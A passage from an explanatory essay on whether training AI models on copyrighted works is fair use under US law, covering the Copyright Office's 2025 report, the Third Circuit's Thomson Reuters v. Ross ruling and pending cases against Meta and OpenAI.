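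Chhabria objected to the speed and scale of what a model can produce, not to how it learns. If a model learned exactly as a child does but could write a million books a day, his concern about the market would remain. A shared mechanism would not excuse the copying either. In its May 2025 report, the US Copyright Office rejected the comparison with human learning as a general defense of training. A student can't copy every book in a library just because the purpose is to learn. The report concluded that some training may be fair use and some may not, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* notes.

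A difference in mechanism wouldn't make training unlawful either. Courts have allowed search engines to copy pictures for their indexes, although a search index doesn't learn as a person does. The mechanism could still matter if a model has stored passages that it can reproduce, but we can test for that without first deciding whether the model learns like a reader. According to Fortune, Alsup noted in *Bartz* that Anthropic had added safeguards to stop its model from producing copies of the books.

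In September 2026, a federal appeals court decided a case about AI training without relying on a comparison with human readers. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Ross had used material based on Thomson Reuters' summaries of legal points to train a search tool that competed with Thomson Reuters' own. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote that the dispute was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The court held that Ross's use of the material was not fair use, because Ross wanted to compete directly and used the summaries for a very similar purpose.

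Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the Third Circuit's decision against Ross as the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. The ruling may not apply to chatbots, because Ross's tool returned passages from existing court opinions and did not write new text. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect other cases to test this soon.

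US courts had not settled the wider question by November 5, 2026 (Williams, 2026, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*). The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* have asked for permission to appeal (Law360, *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*). In a New York case against OpenAI, the Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, has argued that AI training does not serve a transformative purpose and that companies can buy licenses for it. The first trial over Meta's alleged use of pirated books is due to begin on May 3, 2027 (PayAuthors, 2026, *Judge Chhabria moves the first Meta book-piracy trial up to May 3*).
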